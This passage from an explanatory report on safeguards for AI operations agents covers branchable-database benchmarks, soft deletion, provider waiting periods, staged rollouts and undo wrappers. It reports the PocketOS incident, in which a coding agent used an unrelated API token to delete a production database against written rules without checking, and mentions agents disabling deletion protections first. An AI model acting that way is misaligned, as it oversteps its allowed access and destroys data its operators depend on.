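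Each system had two hours per workload. The table gives the number of completed steps where the researchers reported it.

| Workload (total steps) | Neon | Dolt | TigerData | Xata | PostgreSQL, either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development (100) | 25 | Finished | Partial | Failed | Failed |
| Failure reproduction (10) | Finished | Finished | Finished | Failed | Finished |
| Data curation (200) | 26 | Finished | 16 | Failed | Failed |
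| Tree search (1,000) | 33 | 170 | Partial | Failed | Failed |
| Simulation (1,000) | 348 | Timed out | Failed | Failed | Finished |

Neon gives every branch its own computing resources, which keeps queries fast but slows branch operations. It was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and up to 1,500 times slower at switching to one, partly because the researchers had to use Neon's hosted service over a network. It also allowed only 20 live branches. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a summary from the same Columbia University group, notes that Neon documents this as a soft limit.

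Dolt created branches almost instantly but was up to 4,000 times slower than Neon at reading data. All its branches share one server, so total reading speed stopped rising at four active branches. TigerData and Xata took far longer than Dolt or Neon to create branches. Xata's failures are weak evidence about its design, because the company cut off the researchers' access during the tests. PostgreSQL's two methods worked only when the agent could discard each branch immediately after judging it.

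Ang and colleagues attributed Dolt's slow reads to its tree structure, which takes longer to search as branches and changes accumulate, but this is at most part of the explanation. DoltHub, the company that makes Dolt, traced one of the slowest queries to a fault in Dolt's query planner, which ignored the table's index and scanned all 150,000 rows (*BranchBench Performance Update*, 2026). Fixing this cut the query's typical time from 1,032 milliseconds to 1.58, within about 5 percent of PostgreSQL's. A second query, which combines two tables, fell from 44 seconds to 4 but remained about 18 times slower than in PostgreSQL. DoltHub reran only these two queries, so the fixes may not be enough for Dolt to finish the tree search.

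Branching can also use more storage than expected. In the software development workload, where agents added columns and filled them with data, Neon used 4.0 GB and Dolt used 93 MB, even though Neon had completed only a quarter of the steps. Neon's storage figures update only hourly, so the comparison is rough.

BranchBench demands much more of a database than most operations agents would. An agent needs only one branch to rehearse a deletion. In the failure reproduction test, which creates ten branches one after another, four of the six systems finished, and a fifth, PostgreSQL's clone, finished only with the original database disconnected. These results are a reason not to build a search through thousands of database states on today's products, but they don't justify skipping the branch before a migration.

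### State outside the database

A program that uses a database keeps some of the database's state in its own memory. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang et al.) describes an agent that loads data in Python, inspects the database's schema and tries out alternative schemas. If the agent branches only the database, the Python program still has the old schema in memory and may write to a column that no longer exists on the branch. If it branches only the Python program, both copies stay connected to the same database, so an experiment in one changes the data that the other reads.

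Files and running programs can become inconsistent in the same way. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that use Git, a version-control tool, to undo their edits. The files return to their earlier version, but a program that is already running keeps whatever it had loaded from the newer one. Rolling back only the program restores memory that no longer matches the files on disk.

A consistent branch has to include everything the running program depends on. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's running programs and files together. Ang and colleagues are building a similar tool, Checkpoint-lite, which uses a database's own branching where available and otherwise saves the state of the operating system. In early tests, Checkpoint-lite saved 1 GB of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing container tool. Saving only the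 files took 66 milliseconds, whatever their size.

Neither tool can branch a service that belongs to someone else. If the shop clones its whole system, the cloned checkout still has the payment company's address and the shop's real password for it. A test purchase on the clone could charge a real card, and discarding the clone would not refund it. If the clone's settings also contain the production database's address, the agent's "test" deletion would remove real orders. Before the agent starts, someone has to replace those addresses and passwords with test versions or block the clone's network access.

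## The case for delaying deletion: soft deletion, tombstones and waiting periods

Previews and snapshots protect only the people and programs that make them. An agent that is certain a disk is a test copy may make neither, and the agent that emptied its user's database with a Prisma planning command did not know it was deleting anything. A delay that the provider builds into the delete command doesn't depend on the caller's precautions, so it works even when the caller is a tired engineer, a faulty script or an agent that has prepared nothing.

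This is the main argument for making a delay the default on a platform. Abdelwahab describes Railway's aim as putting the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. A delay also causes little inconvenience when the deletion is correct, as most are. The data stays where it is, so nobody has to copy it, and the owner only waits a few days longer to get the space back.

### How soft deletion works

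Soft deletion means hiding or disabling a resource for a set period before destroying its data. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the version that Railway built for its dashboard before the PocketOS incident:

1. Railway checks that the user has permission. Only an administrator can make a destructive change, and has to pass two-factor authentication if the account uses it.
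2. Railway marks the volume in its own records with the time at which it will destroy the data.
3. It e-mails the administrators.
4. It starts a 48-hour timer and waits for a cancellation.
5. If someone cancels, it removes the mark and restores the volume.
6. If nobody does, it destroys the data on the disk and then tidies its records.

During those 48 hours the volume cannot be used. One customer tried to attach a deleted volume to a service and rescue the files by hand. Railway's support bot replied, in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, that the volume was "effectively frozen" and that the way to restore it was the link in the e-mail. Freezing the volume is inconvenient, but it exposes mistakes. If the shop's checkout could keep using a disk marked for deletion, nobody would notice the mistake until the 48 hours were over.

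Railway runs the two-day timer on Temporal, software that records each step of a long job so that the job can resume after a crash or restart. If the job fails with an error, Railway removes the deletion mark and keeps the volume. But the code destroyed the volume immediately if the request did not ask for a delay, or if it lacked the user's identity or the reference number of the change. Delaying those requests too would have been safer, because an incomplete request is more likely to come from a script or an agent than from someone using the dashboard.

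### Tombstones in replicated databases

A tombstone is a marker recording that an item is deleted, though its data may still exist. Soft deletion uses tombstones. Replicated databases, which keep the same data on several machines, also use them, but for a different purpose.

Suppose the shop keeps its customer list on three machines, A, B and C. A customer closes an account while C is offline, so only A and B remove the record. When C returns, the machines compare their copies to repair any differences. C has a record that A and B lack, and nothing in the data shows whether A and B deleted it or never received it. The repair may therefore copy the record back to A and B, making the closed account reappear.

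To prevent this, A and B replace the record with a tombstone that carries the time of the deletion. The tombstone is newer than C's record, so the repair deletes the record on C. The database has to keep the tombstone until every machine has received it. If the database discards it while C is still offline, the account can come back.

Tombstones in a replicated database and soft-deletion markers both have timers, but the tombstone's timer is there to make sure the deletion is permanent, while the soft-deletion timer gives someone a chance to reverse it. The old record may stay on the database's disk for a while, but users generally have no command to restore it. Railway's code uses "tombstone" in another sense, for the entry that remains in its records after it has destroyed a volume's data. An agent that reads "tombstone" in a platform's documentation should not conclude that it can recover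 anything.

### How long providers wait

Encryption keys have the best protection. Destroying a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, and Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* explains that customers can therefore only schedule the destruction, by default 30 days ahead. Google Cloud's *Key version states* gives a permitted range of 24 hours to 120 days for most keys. AWS also requires a wait. Microsoft turns on soft deletion for every new key vault, its store for keys and passwords, and does not let customers turn it off.

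Disks have the least protection. According to AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?*, customers can recover a deleted volume for up to seven days, but only if they have set up a rule. Akamai's *Delete a volume* just warns that deletion "cannot be undone".

| Resource | Provider | Delay without any setup | Length | Early purge by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | AWS | Yes, compulsory | 7–30 days, default 30 | No |
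| Encryption key | Google Cloud | Yes, compulsory for most keys | 1–120 days, default 30 | No |
| Key vault | Microsoft | Yes, compulsory | 7–90 days, default 90 | Yes, unless purge protection is on |
| Stored files | Google Cloud | Yes, but customers can turn it off | 7–90 days, default 7 | No |
| Disk | AWS | No | 1–7 days | No |
| Disk | Railway | Yes | 48 hours | Not from the dashboard |
| Disk | Akamai | No | None | Not applicable |

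These waiting periods seem to follow the cost of storage more closely than the harm a mistake would do. A typical key takes up a few dozen bytes, so keeping it for another month costs almost nothing, while a disk kept after deletion takes up as much space as a live one. But losing the only copy of an encrypted disk is as final as losing its key. An AWS customer with no Recycle Bin rule can't recover a deleted disk, yet has at least a week to cancel the deletion of its encryption key.

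Customers can make up for some of this. An AWS retention rule can cover volumes with a certain tag or every volume in a region. The regional rule is safer because it includes volumes that people forgot to tag. For keys, Google Cloud's *Control key version destruction* describes a setting that sets a minimum wait across an organisation, so that no team can choose a shorter one for its new keys.

### The PocketOS deletion

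PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, an AI coding tool, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent found a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, despite written rules that Crane believes forbade this.

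The agent looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that the token could also delete volumes. The agent then deleted the production database in nine seconds with a single API call. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that a model produces such a "confession" from patterns in its training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model.

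Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data, and the newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

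Railway recovered the data, though many accounts stop at the deletion. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists "significant data loss", and a report in the AI Incident Database dates from before anyone knew whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane confirmed the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of disruption and repair work, which is serious for a small business but much less than permanently losing three months of bookings.

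Crane and Railway describe the backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, so one call destroyed both. Abdelwahab wrote that the call also deleted the backups' entries, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer. Railway's *Backups* documentation supports Crane's account of the ordinary backups. It describes them as copy-on-write and warns that wiping a volume deletes them all. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Either way, the customer had no recent copy within reach after the deletion.

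Railway already knew about the gap, because one of its employees had explained it to antjanlaban, a customer who had mistakenly deleted data through the API on 13 April, eleven days earlier. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* also warned that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". The employee treated antjanlaban's data as lost and did not mention disaster backups, so customers can't count on the provider to attempt a recovery like the one PocketOS received.

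Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay and began delaying the deletion of backups at the same time. It made the change because, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool". If the delay had covered the API on 24 April, Crane could probably have cancelled the deletion that afternoon. On 5 May, shawn-gay (2026) reported a similar mistake in *Postgres DB Recovery*, having deleted the wrong database volume a few minutes earlier. Railway's bot replied that a restoration link was already in the customer's e-mail.

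### Whether anyone notices in time

Crane needed only ten minutes of a 48-hour window because PocketOS stopped working immediately. When a mistake causes no immediate failure, the window may close before anyone notices, so the delay only postpones the loss.

If *q* is the chance that someone notices a wrong deletion before the delay ends, the expected loss per deletion is

*p* × [*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *C*],

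where *p* is again the chance of a mistake, *c* is the cost of a mistake that someone cancels in time, and *C* is the cost of one that nobody does. Take the earlier figures of one mistake in 200 deletions and a loss of $400,000, and suppose that cancelling costs $500 in lost sales. If the shop notices 90 percent of mistakes within 48 hours, its expected loss falls from $2,000 to about $202. If a 30-day delay raises that share to 99 percent, the expected loss is about $22. These figures are invented too, but at both lengths nearly all the remaining loss comes from the mistakes that nobody notices.

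The delay should be longer than the gap between uses of the resource. Google Cloud advises customers to disable a key before scheduling its destruction and to watch the logs for programs that fail without it. If a quarterly job might need the key, the key should stay disabled until that job has run successfully without it. The default 30-day wait before destruction could easily pass between two runs. Disabling has no deadline, so it is the better first step for anything used rarely.

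Warnings also have to reach someone who will act on them. AWS issues its "deleteVolume" event only after destroying a volume, not when the volume enters the Recycle Bin, so a team that relies on that event for its alarm learns of the mistake too late. Railway sends its e-mail when the wait begins, but a 48-hour wait that starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, possibly before anyone at a small company has opened the message.

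Customers can set an alarm for any attempt to use an AWS key that is awaiting deletion, but AWS describes two situations in which the alarm would not help. In the first, a service uses the main key only to unlock a second key, which encrypts the data. Many services work this way, and a program that has already unlocked the second key can keep running normally throughout the waiting period, then fail at its next restart because the main key no longer exists. The second situation involves key pairs, where a public key encrypts messages and a private key decrypts them. People outside AWS who have a copy of the public key can keep encrypting messages that nobody will ever be able to read, and they will get no error or warning.

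Vague status messages can confuse whoever is making the deletion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a Railway customer describes a command that reported a volume as deleted while it was still on the list. The customer tried the command line, the API and several workarounds before learning that the first attempt had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period. The dashboard did not show the volume because it displays each volume on the card of the service that uses it, and no service used this one. An agent could also conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful way to delete the volume. The customer suggested the message "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", from which an agent could learn both that it can stop and that the deletion is still reversible.

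### Storage and other costs

Providers usually charge for data during the waiting period. AWS, for example, bills a volume in the Recycle Bin at the normal price. If the shop pays $80 a month for its orders volume, seven days in the bin cost about $19, which is trivial compared with losing six years of orders.

The cost is harder to justify for temporary data. Suppose a program writes 100 GB of working files every day and deletes them the next. With a seven-day delay, the operator pays to store about 800 GB instead of 100 GB, because about 700 GB of deleted files are retained. Google Cloud recommends keeping such files in a separate storage area with soft deletion turned off.

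Some customers turn soft deletion off across a whole platform. Google made it the default for stored files in March 2024 and, according to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* (2024), began charging for it that September. Instaclustr, a NetApp service that runs databases for other companies, announced that it would disable the feature on all the Google storage it created for its platform, saying that it was unnecessary there and added to customers' costs. That may be reasonable for a company with other backups, but customers who turn off soft deletion lose the protection that the default was meant to provide.

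Soft-deleted resources can also use up quotas and block the reuse of names. Volumes in the Recycle Bin count towards a customer's AWS quota. On Railway, ddsna reached a limit of ten volumes because recently deleted ones still counted, and found a button to restore them but none to confirm their deletion. Nobody can reuse the name of a deleted Azure key vault until the waiting period ends, so an agent that deletes a vault during a routine repair would fail to recreate it under the same name.

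### Data that the law requires a company to erase

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their personal data "without undue delay", and the company generally has a month to respond. A seven-day wait fits within that month, but a 90-day wait is much harder to defend. Neither Google's storage service nor the AWS Recycle Bin lets a customer purge an item early. On Google Cloud, shortening the wait afterwards doesn't help either, because the service applies the period in force when the customer deleted the file. A company therefore has to decide in advance where to keep personal data and how long to delay its deletion there.

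Another method is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy that key on request. This makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups and recycle bins. Google Cloud calls such data "crypto-shredded." But the key has its own waiting period, during which it can be recovered. Google's default is 30 days, and traces of the key can remain in its systems for up to 45 days more. A company that plans to erase data this way should set a short waiting period when it creates the key, because Google does not allow the period to be changed later.

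Delaying deletion can also help companies comply with laws that require them to keep some records for a minimum period. Google warns that destroying a key too early could break such laws.

### Leaked secrets

A company can't let a stolen password keep working for two more days. In October 2026 an intruder broke into Railway and decrypted customers' stored variables, settings that often include passwords and API keys. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) put the number of affected workspaces at about 100,000 at most, or 1.85 percent, in *Incident Report*. Datta (2026) reports in *Railway's security incident* that Railway cancelled all API and project tokens created before the incident and asked AI companies to revoke exposed keys.

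Soft deletion can meet this need if it blocks use immediately and delays only destruction. An AWS encryption key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion. Google's Secret Manager, a store for passwords and similar data, lets customers disable a secret at once and enable it again later. Destruction is immediate by default, but Google Cloud has added an optional delay and an alert when anyone tries to destroy a secret.

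After a password is stolen, the database or service that accepts it has to start rejecting it, because disabling the stored copy does not disable the thief's copy. Datta warns that creating a new password for a Prisma database leaves the old one working, so an agent that does only this has not fixed the leak. Revoking a password should have no waiting period. If the agent revokes the wrong one, some program will fail until someone issues a replacement, but no data is lost.

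### Ways around the delay

A delay is of little use if the agent that deletes a resource can also permanently remove it before the delay ends. Roboflow, which sells tools for building image-recognition systems, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, even when the request comes through its API, but its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* says users can empty the trash immediately. Microsoft's *Soft delete for Azure Cosmos DB (preview)* says an authorised user can also purge a deleted database before its waiting period ends.

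Purge protection, an option for Azure key vaults, blocks permanent deletion until the waiting period ends. Microsoft says that once a customer turns it on, nobody can override it, including Microsoft. Microsoft's backup service is less strict. It keeps the main backups for the full period, but Microsoft notes that users can still delete the snapshots kept for quick restores.

An agent can also weaken the protection before deleting the resource. If it turns off soft deletion for a Google Cloud Storage bucket, files that are already soft-deleted keep their original retention period, but anything it deletes after about 30 seconds is permanently lost. AWS lets customers lock their Recycle Bin retention rules against changes. *Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes* (2022) announced this feature for snapshots and machine images, before Recycle Bin covered volumes.

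Deleting the project or environment that contains data may bypass the delay. Google can't use soft deletion to restore files if the customer deletes the project that contains them. On Railway, a user named ebuka101 asked for help about 24 hours after losing an environment, which is a separate copy of a project's services and data, and pointed to the company's article about its 48-hour window. Railway replied that the article did not cover environments and that the deletion was final. To protect data from project deletion, Google Cloud recommends placing a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion, or keeping copies of critical data in a different project. An agent whose job includes deleting files doesn't need permission to remove the lien or access to the second project.

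## The case for changing a small part first: canaries and staged rollouts

A deletion delay protects data that an agent removes, but many harmful changes remove nothing. If the shop's agent installs a faulty checkout program on every server, a deletion delay can't help, and all the customers run into the fault at once. A staged rollout installs the change on a few servers first and continues to the rest only after a person or a program has seen how it behaves. Unlike previews, snapshots and delays, this reduces the blast radius.

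Advocates of staging point out that some faults appear only in production, because a test copy usually has less traffic, tidier data and cheaper hardware. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) describes a recent case in which Microsoft ran its load tests on servers with fewer processor cores than those in production. The tests missed a bug that took down e-mail for millions of people in November 2026. When testing can't rule out a fault, the operator can only control how many users are exposed to it.

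### How a staged rollout works

The servers or users that receive a change first are the canary. The name comes from the birds that miners once carried to detect gas. A typical rollout has five steps:

1. The team chooses a canary with the same mix of hardware, users and requests as the rest of the system.
2. It chooses a control group of the same size that keeps the old version. It restarts the control servers too, because any freshly started server may be slow at first.
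3. It compares errors, speed and completed orders in the two groups over the same minutes. A comparison with yesterday's figures could mistake the effect of a sale for the effect of the change.
4. It waits for a set period, known as the soak time, in case a fault takes a while to show.
5. If the canary does as well as the control group, the team widens the rollout, perhaps to 10, 50 and then 100 percent, and compares again each time. If the canary does worse, the team halts the rollout and puts the old version back.

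Suppose a service has one million users and the canary contains 1 percent of them. A fault that the team catches at this stage reaches 10,000 users instead of a million. If the team catches nine faults in ten at this stage and the tenth reaches everyone, the average fault reaches 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 109,000 users. Shrinking the canary to 0.1 percent would lower that average only to about 101,000, even if the team still caught nine faults in ten, which is unlikely with a smaller canary.

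How much a canary reveals depends on how many requests it handles. If a fault breaks one request in 1,000 at random, the chance that it shows at least once in 3,000 canary requests is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

For a fault that breaks one request in 10,000, the chance of detecting it falls to 26 percent, and the canary needs about 30,000 requests to bring that chance back to 95 percent.

One failure in the canary is weak evidence against the new version if the old version sometimes fails too. Suppose the old version fails once in 1,000 requests and the new one fails twice. If each group gets 3,000 requests, the control group will average three failures and the canary six, but a canary that was as reliable as the old version would still have six or more about 8 percent of the time. With 30,000 requests each, the averages are 30 and 60, and chance alone would almost never produce a gap that wide.

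A large service can collect that many canary requests in minutes. If the shop's website handles 10,000 requests an hour, a 1 percent canary gets 100 an hour and takes 30 hours to reach 3,000. A 10 percent canary takes three hours but exposes ten times as many customers each hour.

These figures also hold only if the fault affects requests at random. If it affects only customers who pay in yen and the canary serves none of them, no number of requests will reveal it.

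### Feature flags

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while the program runs. A team can install new code everywhere with the flag off, turn it on for 1 percent of users, and turn it off without reinstalling anything. Turning it off stops further harm but doesn't repair data the new code has already written.

Flags can also cause outages. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), a configuration change on 19 May 2025 mistakenly disabled a flag in the service that runs customers' virtual machines. The resulting problems, which included slow or failed creation of new machines in two US regions, lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. Flag changes therefore need the same staging as code changes.

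### Staging a change to a database's structure

When servers share one database, engineers can't try a new schema on 1 percent of it, because the change affects every program immediately. They instead split the change into steps that work with both the old and new programs.

Suppose the shop stores each delivery address as a single piece of text and wants separate columns for street, city and postcode.

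| Step | What changes | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new structure | The database gains three empty columns | Drop them; they hold nothing |
| 2. Write to both | New orders fill the old and new columns, and a background job copies older addresses across | Stop writing to the new columns |
| 3. Move readers | Programs such as the label printer read the new columns, starting with a canary | Read the old column again, which is still up to date |
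| 4. Remove the old structure | The shop drops the old column | Impossible without a saved copy |

Some customers will have typed "ring the blue bell" into the address, and that text fits none of the new columns. If parcels start coming back at step 3, the shop can return to the old column, which still holds the instruction. After step 4, the instruction is gone. Postponing the removal gives such problems time to appear, including those in jobs that run monthly or yearly.

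The shop can also split the last step in two. It can first stop writing to the old column and rename it, so that any program still using it fails visibly, and then drop the column some weeks later. Renaming the column back is quick, but the shop would also have to fill in the addresses of orders placed in the meantime.

### Three worldwide outages in 2025

Google and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, both release most new software in stages. Even so, Google had one worldwide outage in 2025 that began with an unstaged change, and Cloudflare had two. Each time, the company released one change gradually, but a second change skipped the stages.

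| Outage | Released in stages | Spread everywhere at once | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June | A new version of a policy-checking program | A policy with blank fields | 3 hours, longer for some products |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | New database permissions | An oversized data file for detecting bots | About 3 hours; over 5½ for the last services |
| Cloudflare, 5 December | A larger memory buffer | A command turning off a test tool | 25 minutes |

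Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on the June outage. Google traced the outage to Service Control, which checks each API request against the customer's quotas and policies. Google had added a feature to it on 29 May and released the new version region by region. The new code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and nobody created one during the rollout, so the release reached every region without that code running. Two weeks later, an update added a policy of that kind with some fields left blank. Quotas have to be consistent worldwide, so Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

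Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Google (2025). In one of the largest regions, the restarted copies of Service Control all queried the same database at once and overloaded it.

Google believes a feature flag would have exposed the fault, because it normally turns new features on for its own internal projects first. This would have worked only if the bad policy had arrived while the flag was still limited to those projects. Otherwise the code would have gone unused, as it did during the regional rollout. Sending the policy to one region first would have exposed the fault either way. Google promised to send all globally copied data to one region first, to put critical changes behind flags that start switched off, and to let requests through when a check like this one fails.

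Cloudflare (2025) explained that its November outage began while engineers were gradually updating permissions on a database cluster. The updated machines returned duplicate rows to a query that builds a file for recognising automated visitors. The system rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to Cloudflare's whole network. The file normally lists about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, which crashed the program that handles customers' traffic.

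The partial database update also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query sometimes ran on an updated machine and sometimes on an old one, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the automatic updates and sent out an older copy of the file.

In December, Cloudflare was gradually enlarging the buffer in which it inspects incoming requests, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal test tool could not handle the new size. Customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a years-old bug, and websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare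 had planned since November to stage changes of this kind but had not finished the work.

In work that finished in 2026, Cloudflare built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the health of the network and automatically reverses a change if errors rise. If a program can't read a new configuration file, it now keeps using the previous one. Some rollouts also start with customers on the free plan. This makes a fault less harmful, but the canary is less representative because free customers may not use the features that large paying customers depend on.

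All this takes engineering time. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that staged configuration makes little sense for smaller companies because it slows product development. A tool like Snapstone would be excessive for the shop, and its small canaries would take hours to reveal much. But if the shop has four servers, updating one and placing a test order before updating the others takes a few minutes.

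### Comparable outages in 2026

In February 2026, before it had completed those changes, Cloudflare had another outage. It affected customers who bring their own blocks of internet addresses and rely on Cloudflare to tell other networks how to reach them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) attributes the outage to a change in how Cloudflare managed those addresses. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), a cleanup job meant to remove unused blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove them all. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of the total, before engineers reversed the change, and the disruption lasted six hours.

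An operations agent could easily make the same mistake when told to clear out unused resources. Operators can stage bulk deletions like any other change. Cloudflare's job could have withdrawn ten blocks, checked whether any customer lost traffic, and only then continued. Among other measures, Cloudflare promised better monitoring for unusually widespread changes.

A week later, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted all of Google's Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google Cloud (2026) did not say whether the change had been staged, but promised mandatory validation checkpoints in future rollouts. The models shared one filter, so releasing the change one model at a time would have required first splitting the filter into separate copies.

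### Faults that a canary lets through

Reverting a canary restores the old program but doesn't correct the data the new one wrote. Suppose a new checkout program runs on 1 percent of a shop's servers for an hour and records every discount twice. The orders it processed will still have the wrong totals after the team reinstalls the old version. The team can correct them more easily if each order includes the version of the program that wrote it.

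The damage can also spread beyond the canary's own users. If the canary shares a database with the other servers, one faulty command from it can delete every customer's orders. The limit of 10,000 users in the earlier example holds only if the canary can't change anyone else's data.

Some faults take longer to appear than any practical soak time. The bug behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage came from a July update to the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft then moved Teams traffic onto the servers that handled e-mail, while nearly 14 percent of their capacity was out of service. When North American traffic peaked on 12 November, servers began to freeze. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers and froze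 those too, until more than 80 percent had stopped responding.

Microsoft (2026) described that combination of conditions as within normal operating limits. A longer wait would have caught the bug only if the conditions had happened to occur together in that time. Sending extra traffic to a few production servers might have exposed the bug in an afternoon.

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, wrote that by November rollback, staged release and feature flags were "unable to quickly revert the change" because it was months old. Engineers had to write a new update. The failure spread past the partitions that should have confined it to one region, and e-mail traffic took almost 18 hours to return to normal, according to Infoblox. Microsoft installed the fix in large stages, sometimes on more than half of a region at a time, because a slow rollout would have prolonged the outage.

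Other changes are hard to stage because they have to take effect everywhere quickly. Cloudflare sends out its bot-detection file every few minutes because attackers change their methods just as fast. If a customer blocks a stolen password in one region, the thief can keep using it in other regions until the block reaches them.

Some of these changes can still wait a few minutes. On 18 November, Cloudflare's first automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers began to see errors. If a few machines had received each new file five minutes before the others, they would probably have crashed in time to stop the bad file from reaching the rest. The delay would have made the network five minutes slower to recognise new bots.

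### AI-written changes and adaptive rollouts

Fixed waiting times become harder to keep as AI writes more code. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) covers site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running, and describes how Google is preparing for at least four times as many code changes. It predicts that traditional soak times and standard canaries will become bottlenecks.

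Suppose a team makes 20 changes a day and tests each daily release on a canary for 24 hours. If AI raises that to 80 changes a day, the team can put all 80 into one release, but then any of the 80 could be the cause if the canary fails. Or it can keep releasing 20 a day and let the queue grow by 60 a day.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose "Adaptive Progressive Rollouts", in which sensitive automated checks continuously assess the system's health at machine speed. They want these checks to cover programs that produce data as well as those that answer requests, to catch bad data before other programs use it. They also recommend more feature flags, partly because rolling back a whole release can remove newer fixes. They give no measurements of adaptive rollouts and no rule for when a canary has run long enough.

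For faults that affect requests at random, it is better to decide how long to run a canary by counting requests than by counting hours. A canary that handles 1,000 requests a second reaches 30,000 in half a minute, and running it overnight adds little chance of finding such a fault. But faster analysis doesn't shorten the wait for the shop's website to receive enough requests, or for a slow leak to use up a program's memory. An adaptive system would still have to wait days for some changes, and weeks before dropping an old database column.

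Cloudflare already varies the pace of its rollouts by sending updates sooner and more often to its least critical groups of customers. A new release can start before the previous one has reached everyone, and in one week in 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 rollouts of the system that runs customers' programs. Overlapping releases save time, but when errors rise, engineers have to work out which release caused them, so each release needs its own control group.

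## The case for refusing actions that have no undo: transactions for operations agents

Previews, snapshots and staged rollouts work only if someone chooses to use them, and a deletion delay covers only deletions. The strictest approach is to let an operations agent run only actions that have a known undo. Software outside the model enforces this by converting any other action into one that has an undo, or by refusing it.

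Advocates argue that refusing actions that have no undo makes the agent's judgement matter less. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database guessed that it was deleting a test copy. Under this rule, the same wrong guess would have led to a reversible deletion or a refusal. An undo could also make agents more useful, because they could try repairs they are unsure of. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk of "making things worse" as a main barrier to letting agents run critical systems.

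### A wrapper around the cloud's API

The idea is older than language models. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, built an undo system for AWS after meeting the problem in their own product development. Cleaning up after each test was tedious, and a failed test could leave machines and disks in any state. Their software wraps the AWS API and adds three commands: checkpoint, rollback and commit. A session works like this:

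1. At a checkpoint, the wrapper records the state of the customer's resources, such as which machines are running and which disks and addresses belong to them.
2. The administrator or script then works as usual. The wrapper passes most calls on to AWS, but it replaces a deletion with a "pseudo-delete", which only marks the resource as deleted in the wrapper's own records.
3. If something goes wrong, a rollback compares the current state with the checkpoint and works out which API calls lead back to it.
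4. If all is well, a commit accepts the changes, and only then does the wrapper carry out the marked deletions.

The session is a transaction, a group of steps that someone can accept or undo as a whole. A pseudo-delete resembles a provider's soft deletion, but it becomes permanent when someone commits the transaction, not when a timer expires. If nobody notices a mistake for a month, the resource is still there as long as nobody has committed, but an agent that commits immediately after every deletion gets no protection.

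### Why reversing the steps can fail

A simpler kind of undo logs every call and runs the inverse of each, starting with the latest. Garcia-Molina and Salem's sagas compensate for a half-finished job in this order. Weber and colleagues found that this method does not work on AWS.

Some calls take several steps to reverse. If an administrator terminates a machine that has a fixed public address, the wrapper has to undelete the machine, start it and give it back its address.

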